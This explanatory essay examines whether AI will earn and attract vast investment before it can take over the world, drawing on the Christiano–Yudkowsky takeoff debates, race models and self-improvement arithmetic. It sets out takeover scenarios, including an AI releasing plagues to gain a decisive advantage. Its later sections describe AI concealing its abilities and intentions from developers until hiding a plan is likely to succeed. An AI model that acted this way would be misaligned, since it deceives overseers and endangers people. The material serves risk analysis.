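# Will AI become profitable enough to draw huge investment before it can take over the world?

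## What is the disagreement about, and why does the order of events matter?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since at least 2008 about whether AI will earn vast sums before it becomes able to take over the world. Some expect weaker systems to earn huge sums and attract huge investment for several years first. Others think a system capable of taking over could arrive while AI is still a modest part of the economy.

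An AI takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world against people's will. Most people on both sides treat this as a real possibility but disagree about what would come before it. Defenders of the investment argument hold that profitable AI must come before AI able to take over, and that the profits will attract so much investment that no single project is likely to get far ahead of the rest.

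The order matters because it determines how much warning people get. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the two cases. If the economic upheaval comes first, everyone can see that something enormous is under way, researchers can experiment on systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to act. But nobody is in charge, since the outcome depends on messy commercial and political competition. If the danger comes first, safety methods have to be ready in advance, without trial and error. But whoever builds the first dangerous system has complete control over how they do it and doesn't need to lobby anyone. So people who expect the upheaval first should put more effort into policy and institutions, while people who expect the danger first should put more effort now into getting the technical details right.

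### Revenue, run rate, profit and capital expenditure

"AI is making a fortune" can refer to revenue, run rate or profit. Revenue is what customers pay a company. A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. If a company's monthly revenue climbs evenly from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, its December run rate is $24 billion, but its revenue for the year is only $18 billion. Profit is what remains of revenue after costs. If the company spends $25 billion that year on staff, electricity and rented computers, it loses $7 billion even though its run rate doubled.

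Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI mostly means data centres and chips. Accountants spread the cost over the asset's life. Chips that cost $30 billion and last five years reduce profit by $6 billion a year, even though the company pays for them at the start.

Investment can therefore become very large before AI companies make a profit. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, were still losing money. It also described a $200 billion financing structure that Google had assembled with Broadcom, Apollo, Blackstone and Morgan Stanley to pay for Anthropic's chips and data centres. People who invest on that scale are betting on future earnings, and they can do so even if those earnings never arrive.

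### How the dispute developed

The disputed period is called takeoff, when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or when its effect on the world becomes overwhelming. The two need not happen together, since an AI might pass human ability some time before it changes the economy dramatically. Much confusion comes from people measuring one while arguing about the other.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the speed of takeoff in a series of blog posts. According to Alexander, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades and no single moment of change. Hanson also thought the first AIs to bring about such a change would be digital copies of human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced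 much faster than brain copying. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. He argued largely from recursive self-improvement, in which AI researches how to build better AI, and each improvement makes it better at that research.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the question to a much wider readership with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorted takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), he classed takeoffs lasting minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. *AI Takeoff*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, instead defines a "hard" takeoff as one lasting minutes to months, so a six-month takeoff is hard there and moderate for Bostrom.

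Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" also became standard. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. An AI with this advantage could take over the world, but a company or government could also have it, so the term is not a synonym for AI takeover.

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that AI takeoff would probably be slow, and he defined "slow" by economic growth rather than by how long the takeoff lasts. A takeoff is slow by his test if world output (everything the world produces in a year) doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A fast takeoff has no such earlier period of large economic effects. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and almost as useful, so somebody will build it first.

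The word "slow" is misleading here. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year, while doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the fastest sustained growth the world economy has ever had, and it could easily count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

A fast takeoff, as this test defines it, would apparently not be the first in history. AI Impacts, a research group, generalised the test and searched estimates of past world output for any doubling in *n* years that came without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The records for both periods are thin,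 especially for the older one.

### What the test measures

Christiano's test is about economic output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post critical of the test, points out that AI could improve steadily for years and still be too small a share of the economy to affect total output until very late. Christiano replied with arithmetic that shows roughly where the boundary lies.

Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is AI output plus human output. Suppose also that AI output triples every year while human output stays constant. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output equals human output. Over that year, AI output triples and the total rises from two times human output to four times. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total was about equal to human output. The economy therefore roughly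 doubled over those four years, which makes the takeoff slow, though only just.

If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth of what humans produce. By then, the whole economy has expanded by perhaps a quarter over the previous four years, assuming human output grew at an ordinary rate of around 3% a year. This is a fast takeoff even though AI output grew smoothly throughout, so a fast takeoff on this definition doesn't require a sudden breakthrough.

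Christiano expected a slower path than the simple sum implies, partly because humans and AIs produce more together than separately, and partly because computers take time to build. He thought the biggest open question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative, meaning powerful enough to remake the economy. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, he considered a slow takeoff very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the speed of takeoff would depend heavily on how much investors were willing to pay for speculative stakes in AI.

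Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in writing in September 2021, partly in a live chat, and published the exchange that November, but neither persuaded the other. Yudkowsky thought that regulation, or concealment by the AI itself, could keep valuable systems out of economic statistics until it was too late. He also did not accept that an AI able to take over the world had to have useful precursors.

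Christiano's view is closer to Yudkowsky's than the labels suggest. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance even while arguing against it, and raised that to 40–50% in his later reply about the test. Nearly all of this probability was on worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he put a much more abrupt jump at under 10%. Someone could therefore accurately quote Christiano as thinking a fast takeoff is about as likely as not, even though he rejects most of what Yudkowsky expects.

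### Two claims that people run together

The investment argument claims that AI will become profitable and attract investment before it becomes dangerous, and that this investment will keep any developer from getting far ahead of its rivals. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Alexander's essay pairs slow takeoff with many competing actors and fast takeoff with a single one, and that pairing may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the order of events alone.

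Investors might put large sums into AI for a decade, with most of the money going to the leading company because it has the best product and offers them the best odds. Smaller rivals would then drop out while total investment kept rising, so a boom that everyone saw coming could still leave only one developer.

It can also happen without any rival falling further behind in time. A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or near the highest level anyone has reached. Its time lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach its present level. The capability gap is how much more the leader's system can do than the follower's on the same date. Suppose the follower is always six months behind. If some measure of ability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If recursive self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the leader is ahead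 by a factor of 64. Ability doesn't reduce to one number like this, and a factor of 64 on a test might mean little in a conflict, but the capability gap can still grow while the time lead stays constant.

A decisive lead also doesn't require a huge gap in general intelligence. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that a hard takeoff would be sufficient for rapidly gaining a decisive strategic advantage but isn't necessary. The advantage depends on whether an AI's offensive ability in some important field exceeds humanity's ability to defend itself there. His example is an AI that is superhuman at biological warfare but only moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses drone factories that it bought legally to build its own infrastructure. The AI would still need enough practical skill to keep its power stations running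 afterwards, which somewhat raises the level of ability required. But a long period of visible, profitable AI development beforehand would not by itself rule the scenario out.

### Why it matters how close the rivals are

If the second claim is true and several developers stay close, they may be able to check one another. If one company's AI began seizing resources, the others would have similarly strong systems to detect and resist it, and no developer could dictate terms to everyone else. How much this helps depends on whether defence can keep up with attack, and Sotala suspects that attack is often easier. Close rivals also have a reason to cut safety work, since they may lose the lead if they spend time on precautions.

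In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of the worry about safety. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and some maximum *μ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

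Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's margin over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff if it wins. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worthwhile when *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. So the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*.

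When enmity is at its maximum of 1 and the margin is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 60%. If the margin then widens to 0.5, the leader takes every precaution.

Averaging over all possible margins gives the risk before anyone knows who will lead. When *μ* and *e* are both 1 and capabilities are public, the formula yields a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the figures are 50% and 80%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information increased the risk. It does so because a leader that can see a rival just behind it has a reason to take risks. The risk falls when skill counts for more than corner-cutting. Raising *μ* to 4 lowers the two-team figure with public capabilities to about 23%.

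The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts. Its teams can't negotiate, and the contest ends with the first AI, so the model includes the drawback of a close race but leaves out the main benefit, which is that near-equal rivals could check one another afterwards. It also leaves out investment. But if investment narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals while they remain hostile and well informed about each other, the same reasoning implies that the leader will have less room for safety work.

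## Why might AI have to earn large sums before it could take over?

The best-known case for the investment argument is Christiano's 2018 essay. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, he revisited some of Hanson's old arguments there and added new ones. Together with what he said in later debates, his reasoning has five steps:

1. Before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone builds a slightly weaker one.
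2. Developers want their systems to be useful, so the slightly weaker AI is worth nearly as much.
3. Investors see that value coming and pay for it.
4. When people spend heavily on a technology, they soon use up the cheap improvements.
5. So no project jumps far past the rest.

Only the first step of the argument is almost self-evident. The conclusion also depends on three empirical questions: whether the weaker AI is valuable, whether investors act in time, and whether heavy spending uses up the easy gains.

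### What supports each step

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but he points out that "first" can mean an hour earlier, as with the first nuclear reactor (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021, a published debate). The claim therefore means little without a length of time. Christiano expected AI that could push economic growth to 50% a year to arrive years before AI that could push it to 100%.

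Human evolution looks like a counterexample to the claim that the weaker AI is nearly as valuable. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, yet chimpanzees have no factories or laboratories. If the last AI before a world-changing one were like a chimpanzee, nobody would pay much for it. Christiano answers that natural selection favoured reproduction, not the ability to do science or run factories, so those abilities could improve suddenly as a side effect. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects it to increase steadily.

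He reasons the same way about generality, the ability to learn almost any task. If generality is so valuable, developers will accept slow and expensive systems to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky thought this was very plausible, but he didn't think it showed how long those systems would take to become dangerous.

In a second conversation that month, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued about what had happened in evolution. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, which would make even this case look like a continuation of what came before. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three or four times heavier than ours, so our ancestors must have had better mental "algorithms" that made extra brain tissue useful. Cotra replied that elephants have fewer connections between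 their brain cells. She asked whether anyone had calculated how fast brains should have grown if size were what mattered, and Yudkowsky didn't have a calculation ready. Until someone does one, the analogy is weak evidence for either side.

The claim about investors describes a loop between AI progress and investment. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides, explains it using "effective compute", the amount of computing used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. More effective compute produces AI that can automate more tasks and so has more economic impact. This attracts more investment, which pays for better AI. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports a forecast that the researcher Tom Davidson made with a model of this type. He expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value,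 and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. Since the model assumes the loop, the forecast isn't evidence that investors will behave this way. But it shows that a takeoff could be over in four years even with heavy investment and visible economic change.

Yudkowsky also expects the dangerous AI to come from people who set out to build it, since he thinks that is easier than building it by accident. But he doubts that investors will know in advance which research deserves their money.

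Christiano thinks that heavy spending uses up the easy gains in AI, as it does in other industries. Any one AI project might leap forward when it adopts a technique it had been missing. But the leading projects have already "picked the low hanging fruit", so a leap by one of them is much rarer. He said he would be surprised if research costing $X produced something worth far more than $X, though a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case chosen because it worked well. He expects big jumps mainly in areas where few people have been working, and he gave the Go program AlphaGo as an example.

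Progress also becomes steadier when it comes from many small sources. Suppose a hundred improvements each make a system 1% better. Together they make it 2.7 times as good, and a project that finds ten more than its rivals is only about 10% ahead. If the same progress came from one idea, whoever had it first would have a system 2.7 times as good as everyone else's.

Even so, one project could sometimes get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky pointed to chipmaking, where companies have held leads over rivals that were spending billions. Christiano estimated in 2021 that Nvidia's lead let it sell its graphics chips at ten times their cost. He thought the lead had lasted only because the market used to be small, and he expected competitors to catch up. He had already bet on this over the previous year and lost, as Nvidia's shares rose 70% and his other chip shares rose 50%. One year of share prices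 proves little, but a lead can clearly last longer than expected by people who think investment will erase it.

### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano also argued that if someone can raise $X to train an AI able to take over the world, then it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise $X/2 six months earlier for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world". The earlier investors would have had "6 months of absurd profits" before anything better was available.

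If X is $100 billion, the earlier project costs $50 billion and must earn that back, after running costs, in six months. The world economy produces very roughly $100 trillion a year. If the AI raised output by 1%, it would add $500 billion in those six months, and its owners would break even by keeping a tenth of the gain. An AI that radically transformed the world would presumably raise output by much more, so if nobody funded the earlier project, investors would be passing up an enormous profit.

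The same reasoning applies to the $50 billion project. Someone should have raised $25 billion six months before it, or a year before the $100 billion project. Continuing backwards gives about $6 billion two years before the $100 billion project and $400 million four years before. Spending on this path grows fourfold a year.

More generally, if spending on the largest project grows by a factor *g* each year, spending six months before the $X project is $X/√*g*. That equals $X/2 exactly when √*g* = 2, so *g* = 4. Other growth rates give these results for a $100 billion project:

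| Yearly growth in spending | Largest project six months earlier | Time since the largest project cost $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $71 billion | 12 months |
| 4 times | $50 billion | 6 months |
| 10 times | $32 billion | 3.6 months |
| 100 times | $10 billion | 1.8 months |

Christiano's argument suggests that fourfold annual growth is a rough ceiling, not a forecast. If spending only doubles each year, someone was already spending more than half of $X six months earlier, so there is no missed opportunity to explain. If it grows tenfold, the largest project six months earlier cost $32 billion, even though a $50 billion one would have paid for itself. Investors could make that mistake, and Christiano allowed for it. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people went from having spent $100 billion on research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

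An earlier project with half the budget also gets less than half the effective compute. Suppose a dollar buys twice as much effective compute each year, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Six months earlier, it bought about 71% as much, so $X/2 paid for only about 35% of the later project's effective compute. If spending halves with every six months we go back, the figure four years earlier is about 1/4,000. The chain of profitable predecessors ends when the weaker AI is no longer worth what it cost.

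One profitable stage of AI guarantees only six months of warning. Yudkowsky was willing to imagine that somebody might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for half a year, but he thought the next system would still kill everyone. To get from the financing argument to a slow takeoff, Christiano needs AI to be useful enough to repay its investors at several stages in a row.

### Innovation or industry

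In the second conversation, Yudkowsky asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, is more like an innovation or like a performance measure for a large industry as a whole. Christiano agreed that this question captured how their views differed.

An innovation can go from useless to working when a small team adds one missing piece. An industry's performance depends on many components from many firms, and most of those components improve a little each year. Christiano accepts that innovations happen, but he thinks they rarely matter much at first. The first aeroplanes, for example, had to get much better before they were important. By the time an invention has improved that much, many people are working on it with a lot of money, and its progress looks like an industry's.

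By 2021 he thought deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was already a "stereotypical industry" with fewer surprises each year. New ideas, in his view, increasingly helped no more than a modest increase in model size would. His example was the transformer, the design used in most language models. He estimated that an older design, with continued small fixes, lagged behind it by a factor of about three. If that means the older design needs three times as much computing, and spending on computing grows fourfold a year, less than ten months of spending growth would make up the difference.

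Yudkowsky replied that he saw no roadmap to AGI, and that people who like smooth graphs can always find some industry that has one. World output is smooth because it combines so many things, and for the same reason he expects AI to have little visible effect on it until AI bypasses the ordinary economy altogether. Christiano's transformer estimate is decent evidence about language models in 2021, but it doesn't measure how much an undiscovered method would add, which is what worries Yudkowsky.

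### An explosion in a month before an explosion in a day

Explosive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky calls "foom", is a hard case for the investment argument because investors would have no time to respond. Christiano answered that self-improvement would speed up gradually. If an AI could complete the explosion in a day, he argued, then a system years earlier could have done it in a month, so the explosion would have happened with that earlier system.

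He guessed that the time required might halve every year. Getting from a month to a day takes about five halvings, so the AI that needed a month would come about five years before the one that needed a day. An AI that needed two years would come thirteen years before one that needed two hours.

On this trend, the slow explosion finishes before a one-day explosion becomes possible. Waiting for a better AI makes sense only while each month of waiting shortens the process by more than a month. If the time the process takes halves every year, waiting stops making sense once the process would take about 17 months. A developer who started at that point would finish more than seven years before the process could be done in a day.

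Christiano doubted that anyone would leave an AI to improve itself alone for that long, since humans and AI together would make faster progress. In the simplest version, where AI replaces human researchers, he expected AI output to double once a year until AI-driven progress overtook human-driven progress. After that, the doublings would take six months, then three, and so on. Those intervals add up to no more than a year, however many doublings there are. So the last stage could be very fast even if Christiano is right that progress makes no sudden jumps.

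Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, would never explode in capability, however long it ran. At some point, the time an AI needs to do so must therefore drop from "never" to something finite. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expects the first finite time to be short. Christiano expects it to be long and to shrink from there, and he said this was probably the main disagreement.

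### Measuring the dispute in revenue

In 2023 Christiano restated the dispute in a form that people could check before the outcome was known. He proposed measuring AI's revenue before it is powerful enough to double world output every year. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before that point. He suggested that on the fast view the figure could be anywhere from $10 million, which he pictured as ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion.

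He guessed that large, general deep learning systems would earn around $1 billion in 2023 and were on track for $10 billion within two or three years. He could see existing technology reaching $10–100 billion a year without new regulation or further technical progress.

If a believer in fast takeoff thinks the explosion is equally likely to come in each of the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion, then by $1 billion, two of the six have passed without an explosion. That had a probability of 2/3 on the fast view and was certain on the slow view, so the evidence favours the slow view by 3 to 2. Someone who began at even odds should now put 60% on slow takeoff. At $100 billion the evidence favours it by 3 to 1, which gives 75%, and at $1 trillion by 6 to 1, which gives 86%. Christiano later accepted that the range could run up to $100 trillion, which weakens the evidence at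 $100 billion to about 2.3 to 1.

A critic objected that Christiano had invented this forecast for his opponents. The critic said that fast takeoff is a claim about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and implies nothing about the revenue of today's systems. The critic added that it was obvious long ago that ordinary software could earn $1 billion, since translation alone is a market of about $60 billion a year. Both sides would have predicted that much revenue, so it isn't evidence for either.

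This reply is good when AI revenue is $1 billion but poor by the time it reaches $10 trillion. Christiano pointed out that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect today's kind of AI to stop short of transforming the world. He asked where it would stop and why. The critic suggested that it might level off after having about as much impact as the internet or the car. On that view, most of the evidence would arrive only when AI revenue was in the trillions, which is quite late for it to be useful.

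Revenue is an imperfect measure. Christiano thought cost might be a better one, because a company that uses AI for its own research earns no revenue from that use. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo goes further and argues that AI will probably pass a point of no return before growth in world output speeds up at all.

### What would make the argument fail

The slightly weaker AI might arrive only shortly before one that could take over. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to *k* more. When *k* is 0.999, one improvement starts a chain of about 1,000 before the process dies out. When *k* is 1.001, the process can keep growing without limit, even though the two systems are almost identical. The speed of that growth depends on how long each round of improvement takes. At 1.001, the rate of improvement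 takes 693 rounds to double. If every round needs a day of experiments, doubling takes nearly two years, and investors and governments can react. If a round takes a second, doubling takes under 12 minutes.

The weaker AI might be nearly as capable as the stronger one and still not sell. Yudkowsky's example is a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which he considers almost worthless. He also worries about regulation. Christiano replied that growth would start in areas such as factories, solar panels and computer hardware, and that at least one country would probably agree to build.

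Investors might see AI's value too late. In September 2021, during the debate, markets fell over the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which Yudkowsky had read about weeks before. Far more people can trade shares than can fund an AI laboratory, and he asked why AI investors should be any quicker. The fall was small, as Christiano noted, so it is weak evidence. But the financing argument requires somebody with tens of billions of dollars to act on a forecast about a product that doesn't exist yet.

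Heavy spending on AI might miss the research that matters. Yudkowsky thinks advances often come from places where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". Someone could then put $1 billion into the crucial method before anyone else had put in $100 million, even if AI as a whole received a trillion dollars. Christiano thinks this is unlikely because he sees the crucial technology as "all the same stuff" that people already use in the rest of machine learning. He would be wrong if AGI turned out to need a method that today's products don't use.

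Finally, a project could jump ahead because others had held back. Christiano himself thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were at first unwilling or unable, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, to use it to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. Years of progress could then happen all at once, and investors would not have paid for the stages in between.

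## Could an AI become dangerous without first being profitable?

In most of the ways the investment argument could fail, AI would become dangerous before it became profitable. Revenue might also be a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

### Crossing a threshold in self-improvement

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction turns on *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Suppose two AIs each begin with 100 improvements. If *k* never changes, they make this many new improvements in later rounds:

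| Round | *k* = 0.999 | *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 272 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 2.2 million |

The two systems still look much alike after 100 rounds, but after 10,000 one has stopped and the other is exploding. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month before one that is great at it, or possibly only an hour, which is too little time to build a business.

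Christiano replies that human researchers are improving the AI all along. He expects AI to take over research once it is about as fast as the people doing it, just as cultural evolution overtook biological evolution once their speeds were similar. He asked Yudkowsky why AI would overtake people only when it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than in a year.

The chain-reaction arithmetic supports Christiano up to a point. While *k* is below 1, each improvement that people make starts a chain that dies out after a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) improvements. So AI doubles the output of human researchers when *k* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *k* is 0.9. Anyone measuring research output would see *k* approaching 1. An AI that made researchers ten times as productive would also be worth a great deal of money.

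This gives more warning if *k* rises slowly. If it rises by 0.1 a year, research output doubles five years before *k* reaches the threshold. But if one new technique raises *k* from 0.3 to 1.1, researchers go straight from a gain of about 40% to an explosion.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano suggested tracking how fast the computing needed for a given task falls, or how much results improve for the same spending. He also accepted that human gatekeepers might slow research so much that AI never doubled the speed of the whole field, in which case he said he would have been wrong.

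Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, have since worked with seven other economists on simple models of this feedback. They found that the outcome depends on how strongly better models speed up further improvement. They are least sure how much a more capable model would speed up progress in algorithms. A shortage of data, computing or experiments could make an acceleration fade. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

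In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that adding more computing and more AI agents will bring more waste and repetition. He expects this friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential. Nobody has measured the friction well enough to establish whether he is right.

A threshold in self-improvement is therefore possible, but it doesn't by itself make AI dangerous before it is profitable. That would require either *k* to jump most of the way at once or developers to ignore their AI's usefulness for research until very late.

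### Laws, regulators and slow customers

Yudkowsky also expects AI's economic effects to stay small because much of the economy doesn't reward cleverness. He says a company can already design a vaccine in a day but then spends years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Laws that stop companies from hiring people abroad would still apply even if translation software were perfect. He imagines that the company that ends the world will have technology good enough for a true self-driving car but will still be a few years away from regulatory approval.

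He allowed for exceptions. Regulators can easily block a small improvement, he argued, but an invention big enough to get around them can grow enormously. E-gold, an early digital currency, was illegal, so a version 10% better would have been useless. Bitcoin held off regulators long enough to become worth around a trillion dollars. If he had to bet on a sudden jump in AI income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, or AI companions. He could imagine companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry within about ten years.

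These exceptions weaken his objection more than he suggests. AI research consists largely of programming, so a system that could do it would probably also sell very well as a programming tool. Most customers wouldn't need a regulator's approval to use it.

Christiano's reply that growth can begin in factories and computer hardware also applies to the things AI developers need. Chips, power lines, mining equipment and the many other parts of a data centre could all be improved. He thought AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year just by taking over what companies already spend on technology research. Not every business would have to adopt AI. He put Google at about 1% of the US economy and imagined it and its peers growing to 10–20%.

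Regulation could plausibly delay faster growth in world output for years, but it is much less likely to keep AI revenue small. Investors can earn a good return from programmers and data centres even if hospitals and house-building carry on as before. The objection would be stronger if governments restricted the sale of advanced AI but let developers build it, because developers would then have dangerous systems and little income from them.

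### A prototype off to one side

Yudkowsky imagines the dangerous system as a "weird prototype off to one side" of a trillion-dollar industry. This requires what the investor Peter Thiel calls a secret, something people could find out but few yet know. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's view rules out such secrets. For that view to hold, many powerful organisations would have to know the route to AGI and how profitable it was, and start investing as soon as they could. He says a world this efficient would have had vaccine factories ready before Covid, because somebody would have worked out how valuable they would be in a pandemic.

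The investment argument doesn't require everyone to act quickly, since a few rich companies trying many approaches might be enough. Yudkowsky himself could imagine AGI coming from further work on a technology that had already made people rich, though he thought it somewhat less likely to arrive at the height of the rush to profit from that technology.

In a later discussion, a critic of Christiano's view made the objection more precise with an imaginary "Technology X". Suppose a small group invents it and it quickly leads to an AI that transforms the world. Christiano's supporters could still claim to have been right by saying that Technology X, unlike AI, was not a crowded field. If they can decide afterwards what counts as the field, their claim that crowded fields advance smoothly doesn't predict anything.

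Christiano answered that he would be surprised if a neglected technology suddenly overtook the best existing one at a task people care about, even a task as broad as making money. He said this does happen, but accounts for only a small part of technological progress. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and in a large field people notice it and invest in it before it catches up. Forecasters can then track the performance of both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

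How much notice investors get depends on how fast the new approach improves. Suppose it starts out 1% as good as the old one. If its relative performance doubles every year, it catches up in 6.6 years, and investors have plenty of time. If it doubles every month, it catches up in under seven months.

The critic replied that a technology can be dangerous before it is a product. It may go from an idea to a demonstration, then to the best results in a laboratory, and only later to something customers can buy. An AI could take over without the work needed to make it commercial, which includes building a user interface, fitting it in with other software, and solving enough of the alignment problem (getting AI to do what its makers intend) for people to want to use it.

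The critic also imagined a world in which a particle accelerator might create a black hole, and where nobody would judge the danger by comparing the machine's cost with world output. Christiano responded that he was predicting fairly continuous progress in AI *performance*, and was not claiming that the risk would emerge gradually. This is a large concession, because AI could then improve smoothly and predictably and still become able to take over without a gradual build-up of visible harm.

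Heavy investment in ordinary AI could make a neglected method more dangerous. Yudkowsky asked what happens when an exciting early result gets a hundred times as much computing power. Suppose a small team tests Technology X on 1,000 chips inside a company that uses 100,000 to serve its customers. The company could give the team most of those chips within days. On a budget that grew fourfold each year, the same increase would take more than three years. So a boom in ordinary AI builds the equipment that a very different AI could suddenly use at full scale, as long as the new method works on the same chips.

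The investment argument is weakest against the objection that AGI might require a method nobody has discovered yet. As existing methods become more capable, there is less reason to think AGI needs such a method. But nobody knows what methods remain undiscovered, and the people funding today's products have no special reason to find them.

### When revenue understates ability

Suppose AI can do a task for $10 that costs $100 when a person does it. A company with no rivals might charge $90. If several companies offer the same service, the price falls towards $10, even though the AI is just as capable and saves just as much work. If the cost then drops to $1, revenue falls again unless customers buy at least ten times as much. Yudkowsky raised the problem of competition lowering prices when he and Christiano discussed betting on Codex's income.

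This kind of competition weakens the first half of the investment argument more than the second. It may keep profits low, which could put investors off. But prices are low because several developers have similar systems, so no single project is far ahead.

A developer might also keep its best AI for its own research. Technologik's blog post *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that AI companies have strong incentives to get their systems into use across the economy. Selling to customers is an obvious way to pay for chips. But a company doesn't have to sell its best model to earn money. It can sell last year's model and use this year's to build the next one. Its revenue would then reflect what its best system could do a year ago, and if AI is improving quickly, its newest system would be far more capable.

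The third possibility is that the AI hides its abilities. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to conceal 95% of what its actions mean would do nothing suspicious, because it wouldn't want to be caught, whereas one able to conceal everything would act. If a plan takes 100 steps and the AI has a 95% chance of hiding each one, it has about a 0.6% chance of hiding the whole plan. With a 99.9% chance per step, that rises to about 90%. A small gain in ability could therefore lead a cautious AI to act. Until then, developers might mistake its caution for good behaviour and be pleased with it.

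Christiano's claim that slightly weaker systems come first doesn't help much here, since the weaker system has an incentive to look harmless. But people can also be too suspicious. Yudkowsky once thought GPT-3 might be pretending that it couldn't balance brackets, and he offered a $1,000 bounty. Another commenter examined the case and persuaded at least one sceptic that deception was unlikely. GPT-3 was far weaker than later models, so we can learn little about them from this case.

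An AI that hides its abilities or intentions is a bigger problem for people's safety than for the prediction that AI will be profitable before it is dangerous. Developers train AI to do paid work well, and would probably replace a system that hid its skill at that work. But an AI could be excellent at its job, earn billions and hide only its willingness to take over. The profits would then come first, but the AI's behaviour would still give people no warning of the danger.

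### The point of no return

Kokotajlo thinks people should watch for the point of no return, when humans lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, rather than wait for economic growth. That point might come when a company releases a system that is deceiving it, long before the system does anything dramatic.

Faster economic growth and a point of no return would each come some time after the AI abilities that cause them. Suppose AI good enough to speed up the economy appears in year 0, and AI good enough to seize control appears in year 2. Businesses take five years to adopt the first kind, while the second kind takes only one year to seize control. The point of no return then comes in year 3 and faster growth in year 5. Even though the economically useful AI appears first, growth speeds up too late to serve as a warning.

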